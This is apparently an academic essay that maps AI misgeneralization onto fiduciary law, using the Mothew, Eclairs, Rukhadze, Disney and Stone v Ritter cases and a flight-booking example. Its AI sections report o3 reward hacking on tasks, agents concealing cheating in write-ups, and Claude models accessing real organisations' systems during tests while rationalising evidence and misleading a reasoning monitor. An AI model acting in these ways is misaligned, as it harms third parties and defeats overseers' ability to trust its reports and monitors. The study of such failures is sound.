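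These rates are out of date. The top honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of 500 examples, are about 96%. The score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so evading a question or lacking a stable belief also counts as honest. Those two cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model that answered the neutral questions at random would never be scored as lying.

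The benchmark has other limits as evidence of a guilty mind. It uses consistent answers as a practical substitute for belief, and Ren and colleagues accept that people disagree about whether language models believe anything. The researchers wrote scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, and assumed intent from the setting instead of measuring it. They also left out deception by silence, so a model that recommends a sponsored flight without mentioning the sponsorship would not count as lying.

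An investigator could adapt the method to the £80 flight by comparing the travel system's beliefs with its actions. In fresh conversations with no booking to make, the investigator would ask the system when the flight lands and whether the user would be on time. If it consistently answers "21:00" and "no", it was capable of recognising the problem. But this shows only what the system can work out when asked, and it may never have considered the question while booking.

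*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, but its code fetched the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. METR then asked o3 10 times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it said no every time. A person who gave that answer and carried on would be close to what courts call conscious disregard of a duty.

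METR contrasts this with an older system that learned to exploit the scoring of a boat-racing game. That system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was cheating. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for o3's behavior. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference to how often it planned to cheat on another task. Even when METR presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

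Other cases were less clear. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating did match the user's intention. METR also allows that a model might treat the tests as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. On another task, models used programming operations that the instructions prohibited, and METR could not tell whether they had learned to ignore such rules or had forgotten them. Forgetting would be a failure of capability, but the resulting code would look the same.

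The questioning is evidence that, on at least some tasks, o3 could tell what the user wanted and did something else. That doesn't make the cheating a case of goal misgeneralization. METR suspects that training rewarded similar cheating, which would make o3's cheating a product of specification gaming.

### How far to trust a model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators often read it first. o3's reasoning was useful. METR built a classifier to look for cheating in it, and OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries. METR then read the reasoning in the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random. It confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about cheating and closely matched what the model had said in its answers.

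METR warns that developers could easily destroy this source of evidence. If they penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect and to leave the cheating out of its reasoning. The absence of suspicious reasoning would then be only weak evidence that the model isn't cheating.

Questioning a system afterwards is also imperfect. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether it had just told the truth, its answers agreed with their own classification in 83.6% of cases. That is good for a survey of many cases, but risky for judging a single case. The problem seems worse when the work is difficult. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from experience of using AI agents, that they often cheat on very hard, long tasks and don't make this clear in their results.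 It also reports that other agents that continue the work often fail to mention the cheating, partly because the misleading write-ups have convinced them.

A system's self-reports are more useful as evidence when they count against it than when they excuse it. An admission that a plan goes against the user's wishes at least shows that the system can recognise the conflict. But an innocent explanation is harder to interpret, because it could be accurate, invented afterwards, or part of the same faulty reasoning that led to the act.

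### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In 2026, Anthropic had to choose between an innocent and a less innocent explanation for why three of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations during tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes the incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and had given them a practice target, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

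At first Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). In its view, the models had done what the test asked while holding a false but arguably reasonable belief about where they were. The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. A more recent research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped, which Anthropic found encouraging.

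In September, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. Its new diagnosis was that the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they recklessly kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm.

To test the reasoning of Mythos 5, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only 1% that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address the question for the remaining 27%. The research model judged 66% of its evidence to be signs of a real system when shown each piece out of context, compared with 31% while it was deliberating about whether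 the internet was real.

The comparison is not quite fair to the models. The copies had to answer a direct question, and they judged each item without the earlier context, in which the original model had learned that it had no internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should read a single odd detail differently from someone with no expectations. But that excuse wears out as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts with a probability of only 0.05 that the system is real, and each independent clue is three times as likely to appear in a real system as in a simulated one. After n clues, the odds that it is real are

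(0.05 / 0.95) × 3ⁿ

Three clues bring the probability to 0.59, and five bring it to 0.93. The clues in the incidents were not all independent, and some pointed to the opposite conclusion, but Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions without ever running a systematic check. The instruction in the prompt can explain Mythos 5's first assumption much better than its last.

Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its harmful plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it carried out the plan, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence had grown stronger. It admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note (27% of cases, compared with 13% otherwise). When it had admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why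 it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

For a more direct test of causes, Anthropic edited the records and ran the models again from selected points. The main results were as follows:

| Model | Change to the record | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | Acted outside the exercise in about 45% of re-runs | About 45% |
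| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted systems, just before the action | Stopped in 0% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 0% | 40% |
| Research model | Clues altered to look fake | Backed off in 5.5% | 0% |
| Research model | Reasoning made to begin by saying the target was real | Backed off in 5.5% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing a long-established business | Acted against the target in about 69% | About 67% |
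| Opus 4.7 | Notice in the target system that access was not permitted | Acted against the target in about 69% | About 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator forbidding access | Acted against the target in about 69% | 0% |

The stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted as often as before. If a false belief had been driving its actions, weakening that belief should have reduced them. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from pursuing its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs. This is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis, at least for this model.

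The research model's decision to stop now looks less reassuring. Anthropic re-ran it from the moment it recognised a real company, for up to ten actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of re-runs. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would need about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic points out that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely. Still, the model had continued partly because it had no way to give up. When Anthropic gave it a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target.

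Opus 4.7 was instead mistaken about the limits of its mandate. When asked whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time, so a belief that it was in a simulation can't explain its conduct. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission, but when Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none. The re-runs support this explanation, since evidence about permission affected the model greatly, while evidence about whether the target was real hardly affected it. It could have discovered its mistake by asking itself who had given it permission.

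Anthropic's tools for reading activations gave weaker evidence. One describes in writing what the activations represent. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description indicated that the surroundings were real. Such tools can invent things, and Anthropic treats the finding as inconclusive. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, since researchers have the most experience interpreting them, even though these misled it in July.

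The claim that everything was simulated also misled a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Investigators can do the same with little effort by judging the conduct before they read the explanation.

Re-running a record has its own weakness, because the record already contains the earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. Anthropic therefore built a simulated exercise in which models started afresh and could succeed only by going outside the permitted limits. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to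 provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly regarded the situation as fake in some way, so those runs can't show what it would do if it believed the harm was real.

The search for a cause in training was also inconclusive. Anthropic suggests that models may be too ready to conclude that they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in simulations. That conclusion was usually correct in training but false on the real internet. This would resemble goal misgeneralization, except that the model carries over a belief from training rather than a goal. The hypothesis fits poorly with the re-runs in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the system might be real and carried on, so it can be at most part of the explanation.

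Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, and the copies of Mythos 5 could usually recognise evidence of a real system. The model in the incident therefore had the relevant skill and was pursuing its assigned task. Its mistake was in how it weighed evidence about harm to others, and neither published definition of goal misgeneralization was written to cover that kind of mistake.

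## How courts separate disloyalty from carelessness

Anthropic's second diagnosis was that its models had acted recklessly, without pursuing a rival goal. When a human agent acts this way, a court may have to decide whether the conduct was disloyal or only careless, and the answer can determine the outcome of the case. English and American courts agree that an agent who secretly favours someone else is disloyal and that one who makes an honest mistake is not. The harder cases fall between these two, such as a director who uses a power honestly but for the wrong purpose, or one who knows about a duty and ignores it.

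### Honest mistakes in English law

In the leading English case, Mr and Mrs Towers were buying a house in Romford for £73,000 in August 1988, and a building society agreed to lend them £59,000. The same solicitor acted for the buyers and the lender, as was usual. The lender insisted that the buyers find the other £14,000 themselves, without a second mortgage. But their bank had agreed to leave £3,350 of an old debt outstanding, secured by a second mortgage on the new house. The solicitor knew this, but he either forgot it or failed to see that he had to report it. He told the lender that, to the best of his knowledge, the buyers were not borrowing the balance. The buyers soon defaulted, and the lender recovered a little under £53,000 by selling the house.

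In the Court of Appeal case *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), the solicitor admitted negligence and breach of contract, and nobody accused him of dishonesty. The lender also had a tactical reason to allege breach of trust and fiduciary duty. In the lower courts, both sides accepted that it could recover damages for negligence only if it would have refused the loan had it known the facts. It was doubtful that the lender would have refused, because it later consented to the bank's mortgage without complaint. The lender argued that it didn't have to prove this in equity, the branch of English law that governs trusts and fiduciaries. The lower courts agreed and ordered the solicitor to pay the whole shortfall.

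The Court of Appeal reversed that order. In *Bristol & West Building Society v Mothew*, Lord Justice Millett treated disloyalty as a different kind of fault from incompetence, rather than a worse degree of it: "A servant who loyally does his incompetent best for his master is not unfaithful". The solicitor's error helped the buyers at the lender's expense, but according to *Estates Gazette*'s summary of the ruling, he had not preferred one client to the other, and this effect of his negligence was unintended. So an act that benefits the other side doesn't prove that the agent was serving that side.

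Some forms of disloyalty don't depend on intention. Millett explained that a fiduciary who acts for two principals with potentially conflicting interests breaches the duty of loyalty unless both have given informed consent. The solicitor in this case didn't breach the duty in this way because the lender knew that he also acted for the buyers. If a fiduciary can't perform his duty to one principal without failing in his duty to the other, he may have to stop acting for at least one of them. A claimant can therefore prove disloyalty by showing that the agent took up a forbidden position. If the position was permitted, the claimant has to show that the agent used it to favour someone else.

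An honest mistake can be very foolish without being disloyal. In a 1999 case that *Estates Gazette* reported as *Birmingham Midshires Building Society v Infields (a firm)*, a solicitor acted for both a lender and a doctor borrowing £118,000 towards a £130,000 flat. The doctor had told the lender that he would live there, and the loan terms forbade letting without the lender's consent. The solicitor knew that the doctor spent most of his time in Nigeria, but he confirmed that the doctor would meet all the lender's conditions because he assumed, without checking, that the lender had agreed to the letting. The doctor fell behind with the payments, and in 1995 the lender sold the flat for £65,000.

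The lender sued in March 1998, more than eight years after the purchase. The solicitor's firm admitted negligence, but the judge held that the lender had brought that claim too late. The claim for disloyalty also failed, because the lender had to prove that the solicitor had intentionally preferred the borrower's interests to the lender's. In the words of a case summary of *Birmingham Midshires Building Society v Infields (A Firm)*, the betrayal "must be a deliberate act". A solicitor who honestly believes that both clients have agreed to an arrangement isn't choosing between them. Nor could the lender extend the time limit by arguing that the solicitor had deliberately hidden the facts, because he thought there was nothing to hide.

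A deliberate act need not be malicious. *Estates Gazette*'s *Nationwide Building Society v Balmer Radmore and related actions* reports twelve cases, decided together in 1999, about solicitors who had failed to warn a lender of possible fraud. In nearly all of them, a buyer and an accomplice had inflated the price of a property to obtain a larger loan. The judge held that a lender alleging disloyalty must show that the solicitor intentionally withheld information he was obliged to give, but need not show bad faith. A solicitor acting for both lender and borrower who stays silent to protect the borrower's confidences has chosen one client over the other, even if he wishes the lender no harm.

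Nine of the twelve solicitors lost. The judge found three of the nine disloyal and the other six only in breach of contract. In the six contract cases, he reduced the damages by between 30% and 90% because the lenders had also been careless, but he made no such reduction for the disloyal solicitors.

### A power used for the wrong purpose

Good faith does not protect a fiduciary who uses a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. This proper purpose rule grew out of an eighteenth-century doctrine called "fraud on a power", though the doctrine never required fraud. Section 171(b) of the Companies Act 2006 codifies the rule for British company directors, who must "only exercise powers for the purposes for which they are conferred".

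In the UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), Lord Sumption distinguished exceeding a power from abusing it. A director exceeds a power by doing something the company's rules don't allow, and abuses it by acting within the rules for an improper reason. Only abuse falls under the proper purpose rule, so a court applying that rule has to find out why the directors acted.

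JKX was an oil and gas company listed in London. In 2013, its directors came to believe that two shareholders, Eclairs with 27.55% of the shares and Glengary with 11.45%, were secretly cooperating to gain control of the company without paying a proper price. A public company can demand to know who has an interest in its shares and what agreements they have made. Article 42 of JKX's rules allowed the board to suspend a shareholder's votes if it had reasonable cause to believe that the answers were false. Both shareholders denied having any agreement. The directors suspended their votes six days before the annual meeting, where the two could have blocked several of the board's proposals.

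The trial judge found that the directors had reasonable grounds for disbelieving the answers and wanted to benefit the company. But of the six directors who gave evidence, only one had mainly wanted to obtain the information. Another gave about equal weight to the information and the vote, and four saw the suspension as a useful way to win the vote.

All five Supreme Court justices held that the suspension was improper. The board could use Article 42 to press shareholders for answers, to protect the company from taking decisions without those answers, and to penalise shareholders who withheld them. Suspending votes might well change the result of a meeting, but the board could not suspend them for that purpose. The shareholders had the right to decide how to vote and owed the company no loyalty. The directors' honest belief that they were helping the company did not excuse them, because a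 director must act for a proper purpose as well as in good faith.

Two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal had disagreed. They thought it unrealistic to expect directors in a battle for control to ignore the effect on the vote, and asked why the law should protect a shareholder who only had to tell the truth to keep its votes. Sumption replied that the rule is most valuable in such a battle because directors are then most tempted to misuse their powers. He also pointed out that a shareholder might tell the truth and still lose its votes, since the board needed only reasonable grounds to disbelieve it and could be wrong.

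### Decisions with mixed purposes

Company directors often have several purposes at once. English courts had generally set aside a decision if its "primary or dominant" purpose was improper. Sumption saw two ways to identify that purpose. A court could look for the purpose the directors felt most strongly about, or ask whether they would have made the decision without the improper purpose. He preferred the second approach, known as a but-for test.

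The strongest-purpose test and the but-for test usually give the same result, but they can differ. Suppose a board acts only if its reasons add up to at least 10. If its proper reasons have a weight of 7 and its improper ones a weight of 4, the decision passes the strongest-purpose test but fails the but-for test, because the proper reasons would not have been enough by themselves. If the proper reasons have a weight of 10 and the improper ones 12, the decision fails the strongest-purpose test but passes the but-for test, because the board would have acted without the improper reasons. At the trial, Eclairs and Glengary proposed a stricter rule, under which a court would set aside a decision that failed either test.

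Sumption objected that measuring the strength of purposes is impractical because directors whose reasons all support the same decision have no need to rank them. Any ranking they produce later in court is likely to be artificial and defensive. A director may also know that a decision will bring an improper advantage, and even welcome it, without having made the decision for that reason.

Sumption also objected in principle that, because the Act says "only", a director who acts partly for an improper purpose has already breached the duty, however minor that purpose was. He thought the only rational reason for courts to let some of these decisions stand is that the improper purpose made no difference and so caused no injustice. He suggested that the rule might be stricter where directors acted dishonestly or in their own interest.

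Sumption found support in *Howard Smith v Ampol* (1974), an appeal from Australia. The directors issued new shares to raise money that the company needed, but the issue also reduced the majority shareholders, who opposed a takeover, to a minority. The need was not yet critical, and the company normally borrowed instead. As he read the case, the directors would not have issued the shares at that time if they had not wanted to weaken the majority.

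Only Lord Hodge joined this part of the judgment, and the majority left the but-for test undecided. Lord Mance, supported by Lord Neuberger, had some sympathy for the test but declined to adopt it because the parties had not argued the point. He doubted that *Howard Smith* clearly supported it, and he thought directors could be just as defensive about what they would have done as about how strongly they felt. He thought their messages and discussions at the time would probably show their main purpose more easily than what they would have done otherwise. He also asked whether directors would have to show that they would probably have made the same decision, or inevitably. Lord Clarke was inclined to agree with Lord Sumption but preferred to wait for full argument.

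Mance's worry about hypothetical questions was realistic. The trial judge in *Eclairs* had thought it "virtually inevitable" that the JKX board would have suspended the votes even if it had considered only proper purposes. But the company had not defended itself on that basis, so the shareholders had no chance to question the directors about it. Sumption added that a court can weigh only purposes that the directors actually had, so a good reason that did not influence them cannot justify their decision.

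### Profits that harmed nobody

English law is stricter still about profits that a fiduciary makes from the position. Under the profit rule, the fiduciary must hand them over to the principal unless the principal gave fully informed consent. In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), three businessmen asked the UK Supreme Court to relax this rule.

The men had held senior positions in a business that hoped to recover assets for the family of a deceased Georgian businessman. *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes how relations soured and the men left to pursue the opportunity themselves. They signed a contract with the family in October 2012, and the court put their profits at $179 million. The trial judge let them keep 25% for their work and ordered them to pay the remaining $134 million,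 plus interest.

The men argued that a fiduciary should not have to give up a profit that he could have made without breaching his duty. All seven justices dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs, writing for four of them, explained that in equity the profit belongs to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes it. Handing it over is not compensation, so the fiduciary must do so even if the principal lost nothing. The rule is meant to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, and it would deter them less if they could hope to keep the profit by arguing about what might have happened.

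These three men had diverted a business opportunity from the people they worked for, so the rule's effect on honest people is clearer from two older decisions, which the men had asked the court to depart from. In *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* (1942), a company could not afford all the shares in a new subsidiary, so its directors bought some with their own money and later sold them at a profit. They had acted in good faith, but the House of Lords made them pay the profit to the company. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries used information they had obtained through the trust to buy control of a company in which the trust held shares. They improved the company, and the trust gained too. The House of Lords accepted that they were honest but still made them give up their profits, minus a generous allowance for their work. A fiduciary can therefore break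 the profit rule while acting in good faith and leaving the principal better off.

The justices in *Rukhadze* disagreed about why the profit rule applies. Lord Briggs held that the duty to hand over profits is part of being a fiduciary and doesn't depend on a separate breach. Lord Leggatt described the rule as a remedy for using the principal's property, information or opportunities without authority. In his view, a but-for test already applied, and the men would have made none of the money if they had not taken the opportunity. Lord Burrows also called the rule a remedy for a wrong, but he held that it doesn't matter whether the wrongdoer could have earned the same profit lawfully. Lady Rose thought that any reform was for Parliament. Wilde's *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule* questions the court's approach and, at least in part, the outcome. Given this disagreement, one can't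 simply call every application of the profit rule a finding of disloyalty, because on Lord Briggs's view an honest fiduciary may owe the money without having betrayed anyone.

### Care and bad faith in American law

American agency law judges care by the objective standard in section 8.08 of the Restatement, though the agent and the principal can agree on a different one. An agent who claims to have special skills must perform as well as someone who has them. For example, a bookkeeper who advertises as a tax specialist breaches the duty of care by missing something that tax specialists normally catch, even after working hard and sincerely for the client. The breach does not show whether the bookkeeper was loyal.

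The standard for company directors is more lenient in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. A director there breaches the duty of care only through gross negligence. Under section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation law, a company can also shield its directors from damages for breaches of that duty, but not for disloyalty or acts not in good faith. Shareholders who want damages from directors therefore have a strong incentive to present carelessness as disloyalty or bad faith.

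They tried this after Disney hired the talent agent Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him 14 months later with a severance package worth about $130 million. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006) describes a rather informal hiring process. Until mid-August 1995, only three directors knew the terms under negotiation. One of them had warned the chief executive and Ovitz that the stock options would attract "very strong criticism". The committee responsible for executive pay discussed the contract at a one-hour meeting that also covered other business, and its members received a summary of the terms instead of the draft. But two directors and an outside consultant had analysed the cost of the package beforehand.

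The court upheld a judgment in favour of all the defendants. According to Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation*, it found that the directors had met even the ordinary standard of care, so it did not need to rely on the protective clause in Disney's charter. According to the Lipton Archive's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Disney Case the Business Judgement Rule Prevails* (2006), the court also rejected the shareholders' argument that deciding without enough information or deliberation was itself bad faith. It held that gross negligence alone is not bad faith. Bad faith does include an actual intent to do harm and "intentional dereliction of duty, a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities".

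Five months later, the same court decided which duty a director breaches by consciously disregarding a responsibility. AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, had unknowingly held accounts for a fraud in which more than forty people invested in overseas clinics that did not exist. At least one employee had suspected something illegal in 2000, but the bank did not report this to the authorities on time. In 2004, it paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Two shareholders sued the directors, alleging that they had set up none of the monitoring the law required. The shareholders accepted that the directors had not known about the violations or had any warning of them.

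In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court took three examples of bad faith from its Disney decision: acting for a purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and intentionally failing to perform a known duty. It held that good faith is a condition of loyalty, not a separate duty alongside care and loyalty. A director is loyal only if she honestly believes she is acting in the company's best interests. A Delaware director can therefore be disloyal without a conflict of interest. If she knows she should be supervising the company and doesn't bother, she is disloyal even though she gains nothing and favours nobody.

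This changed how Delaware classified failures of supervision. In 1963, its Supreme Court had held that directors who had no cause for suspicion didn't need a "corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing. In *Caremark* (1996), a lower court said that boards must make sure a reasonable system for reporting information exists, but that only a "sustained or systematic failure" would make directors liable. The law firm Morris James notes that the *Caremark* shareholders had presented the failure as a breach of the duty of care. Since *Stone*, such a failure has been a breach of the duty of loyalty, but the claimant has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The AmSouth shareholders lost because documents they relied on showed that the board had set up a reporting system. The system's failure to catch the fraud did not prove that the directors had ignored their duty.

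The 2008 Delaware case *McPadden* shows that even serious carelessness can breach only the duty of care. The board of a software company, i2 Technologies, put an executive named Dubreville in charge of selling a subsidiary, although he wanted to buy it himself. A group he led bought it for $3 million and later sold it for more than $25 million. The court thought the shareholder's account, if true, showed gross negligence by the directors but not bad faith. Because the company's charter protected the directors from damages for carelessness, the court dismissed the claims against them, but it allowed a claim against Dubreville to go ahead.

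### What loyalty requires, and how to prove its absence

Legal scholars disagree about what these decisions have in common. One of the field's pressing problems, according to *Four Questions on Fiduciaries* (Worthington, 2016), is which obligations set fiduciaries apart. Part of the difficulty, as *What is the purpose of the ongoing use of fiduciary duties* explains, is that the rules against conflicts and secret profits are prohibitions, whereas "loyalty" sounds like a positive obligation to serve someone.

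Lionel Smith put the positive obligation first in *The Motive, Not the Deed* (2003). He argued that a loyal fiduciary tries to do what he believes is best for the principal, so the same act can be loyal or disloyal depending on why he did it. Because motives are hard to prove, and a fiduciary may deceive even himself about them, the strict rules on conflicts and profits apply without proof of motive in the situations where a bad motive is most likely. Smith's later work instead explains the profit rule as a rule about who is entitled to the money, which is close to Briggs's view in *Rukhadze*.

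In *Intentions, Compliance, and Fiduciary Obligations* (2014), Stephen Galoob and Ethan Leib also consider the fiduciary's state of mind, but they concentrate on deliberation. They argue that a fiduciary can't fulfil the duty of loyalty by outward behaviour alone. The principal's interests must reliably shape how the fiduciary thinks about what to do. In their view, someone who would have abandoned the principal if circumstances had been slightly different was not loyal, even if everything turned out well.

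In *Fiduciary Loyalty* (2010), Matthew Conaglen rejects this focus on state of mind. He argues that fiduciary duties protect the performance of a person's other duties, such as the duty to give careful advice, by keeping the person away from influences that might interfere. On his account, the rules against conflict and profit are the substance of loyalty rather than a way of catching bad motives, so a person can break them with good intentions.

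The three accounts require different evidence. Suppose a financial adviser recommends the fund that is best for her client and secretly accepts a commission from it. For Conaglen, the client has to prove only the commission and the lack of informed consent. Smith would need to know whether the adviser recommended the fund for the client's sake, although the client could still claim the commission without proving the adviser's motive. Galoob and Leib would also want to know what the adviser would have recommended if another fund had been better. The adviser's notes, her other recommendations and her reaction to a change in the commission could help answer that question.

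None of these accounts fits every decision well. Conaglen's easily explains why honest people had to give up their profits in *Boardman*, whereas on an account based on motive, the profit rule must be either a precaution or separate from loyalty. Smith's account explains *Infields* more easily, because the claim depended on whether the solicitor had intended to prefer the borrower. *Eclairs* also depended on the directors' reasons, but their motive was to help the company, so a well-meaning fiduciary can still act for a forbidden purpose. Conaglen's defenders can answer that the proper purpose rule is separate from loyalty, and the Companies Act does list it separately from the duty to avoid conflicts of interest.

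The hardest case for Conaglen's account is the Delaware director who knowingly neglects her job. She has no conflict of interest and makes no profit, so on his account she has deliberately breached another duty but has not been disloyal. Galoob and Leib can call her disloyal because the company's interests did not shape her thinking as they should have. But to prove this, a claimant would need evidence of what she knew and how she responded, not just a bad result.

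## Matching misgeneralization to the legal duties

A human travel agent who booked the £80 flight might have been careless, disobedient or disloyal, depending on why she booked it. Each of the four possible causes can be matched to a breach of duty by asking which duty she would have breached if she had acted for the same reason as the AI system. No court would ask this, since any claim would be against a company, but the comparison tests whether Nay's suggestion also works for failures. If it does, goal misgeneralization should correspond to disloyalty and capability misgeneralization to carelessness. Conversely, disloyal conduct should involve a misgeneralized goal.

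### The late booking under each duty

The table assumes that the user typed the deadline and set no budget, and that only one cause is at work.

| Cause | Kind of AI failure | Closest legal fault | Strongest contrary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misread the time zone | Capability misgeneralization, if it read times correctly in training | Carelessness | Disobedience, because the user said 18:00 |
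| The system pursues the lowest price | Goal misgeneralization, if the training reward was correct | Disobedience or improper purpose | Disloyalty, because the user's interests never guided the choice |
| The provider earns a commission | Often none, because the system does what the provider wanted | Disloyalty by the provider | No breach, because the user knew and agreed |
| The system noted the deadline and went ahead | Unclear | Bad faith | Carelessness, because the system lost track of the deadline before it paid |

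Misreading the time zone is the easiest cause to classify, because a competent travel agent checks a flight's local arrival time. Care and obedience are hard to separate, though. An earlier draft of Cheong and colleagues' *Agents Aren't Agents* treats misread instructions as a shortfall in care, while the later version discusses missed instructions under obedience. Care seems the better label here, because the system interpreted the instruction correctly but got a fact about the flight wrong. The provider's loyalty would be in question only if the provider knew about the error and left it uncorrected because late flights paid a commission.

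A system that pursues the lowest price is harder to classify. Lord Sumption's distinction between exceeding a power and abusing it helps. If the user typed the deadline, the system had no authority to book a flight that missed it, and the fault is disobedience. If the deadline appeared only in a calendar that the user had connected for planning trips, the booking fit the words of the request, but the system used its booking power for a purpose other than getting the user there on time. That resembles the JKX directors, who honestly used a power for the wrong purpose. The system did not put anyone else's interests ahead of the user's in either version, and saving money was part of what the user wanted.

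The comparison with the directors is imperfect because they had reasons that a court could question them about, whereas "pursues the lowest price" may only describe how the system behaves. An investigator can still use the but-for test. If both flights cost £100, a system that gives the deadline no weight has no basis for choosing between them, while one that gives it some weight will book the punctual flight. The investigator can then raise the price of the punctual flight until the system switches. A switch at £101 would mean that the deadline is little more than a tie-breaker, whereas a switch at £135 would mean that the system gives the deadline substantial weight, but still too little. The second result looks more like poor judgement, which is a matter of care, than like a wrong purpose.

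The commission is a matter of loyalty because the provider has a financial interest in a booking that harms its user. A provider that rewards commission in training, or hints at it in the system prompt, gets the system it wanted, so nothing has misgeneralized. The system's preference for fares that pay commission would be goal misgeneralization only if the provider had rewarded value to the user, and those fares had happened to be the best ones in training. The provider would then still have received an unauthorised profit, even though nobody had chosen to favour those fares. The training reward and the prompts would show which happened. A record of the user's informed consent could excuse the commission.

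A system that notes the deadline and books the late flight anyway resembles a Delaware director who knows her duty and ignores it. Delaware courts treat that as bad faith, and therefore as disloyalty. But the note shows only that the system registered the deadline at some point. It may have been pursuing the lowest price or exploiting a reward that counted completed bookings, or it may have forgotten the deadline by the time it paid. An investigator can copy the system just before the purchase and ask the copy when the flight lands and whether that is early enough. The original should continue without being asked, since the question might remind it of the deadline. If the copy answers correctly and the original still books the flight, bad faith remains the closest label, but if the copy answers wrongly, carelessness fits better.

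Only the case of the misread time zone fits the proposed match. The misgeneralized goal is not clearly disloyal, and the provider can be disloyal even if its system has not misgeneralized.

### Breaches without misgeneralization

The gap is wider when we start from the law, because a provider can breach the duty of loyalty without any misgeneralization by the system. In a variation on the travel case, the system books the £120 flight, the user arrives at 16:00, and the airline pays the provider a £6 commission that the user doesn't know about. The system pursued the intended goal and achieved it. In the earlier notation, it chose the booking with the highest R. But if the provider is the user's agent, the provider has made an unauthorised profit in breach of the loyalty rules, and it owes the user £6 even though the user lost nothing. Replaying the booking without the commission wouldn't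 reveal the breach, because the system would book the same flight, so the evidence has to come from the provider's accounts.

Both published definitions of goal misgeneralization require a goal that shows in behaviour, and the wish for the commission made no difference to the booking. The booking therefore meets neither definition, even if we treat the provider and its system as a single agent that wanted the commission.

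Carelessness doesn't imply capability misgeneralization either. A system that could never read a 24-hour clock has not lost a skill, but a company that lets it book flights is careless. A system may also be careless by not using a skill it has. Conversely, a system can lose competence without anyone being careless. For example, an airline might change overnight how its website displays arrival times, in a way that would mislead any competent agent.

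The origin of a fault, which separates goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, matters to an engineer but makes little difference to a client. A clerk who always books the cheapest fare because her trainer praised it wrongs the client in the same way as a clerk who picked up the habit despite sound training. The same legal label will therefore usually suit both faults. The clerk's training becomes relevant if the client claims that her employer trained her carelessly.

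### Whether a wrong goal is disloyal

A defender of the match can reply that this view of loyalty is too narrow, because loyalty concerns whose ends guide the agent's judgement. Someone who hands over a decision wants the agent to decide according to what is best for them. An agent who reliably decides by a different standard has failed to do that, wherever the standard came from. The price-seeking system looked for the cheapest flight, and it would have done the same for a user rushing to a hospital.

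Galoob and Leib's account supports this defence because it requires the principal's interests to shape the fiduciary's thinking reliably. Since a small change in circumstances would have led the system to stop serving the user, the account even implies that the system was disloyal throughout its training, when every booking was right, and that the distribution shift only exposed the disloyalty.

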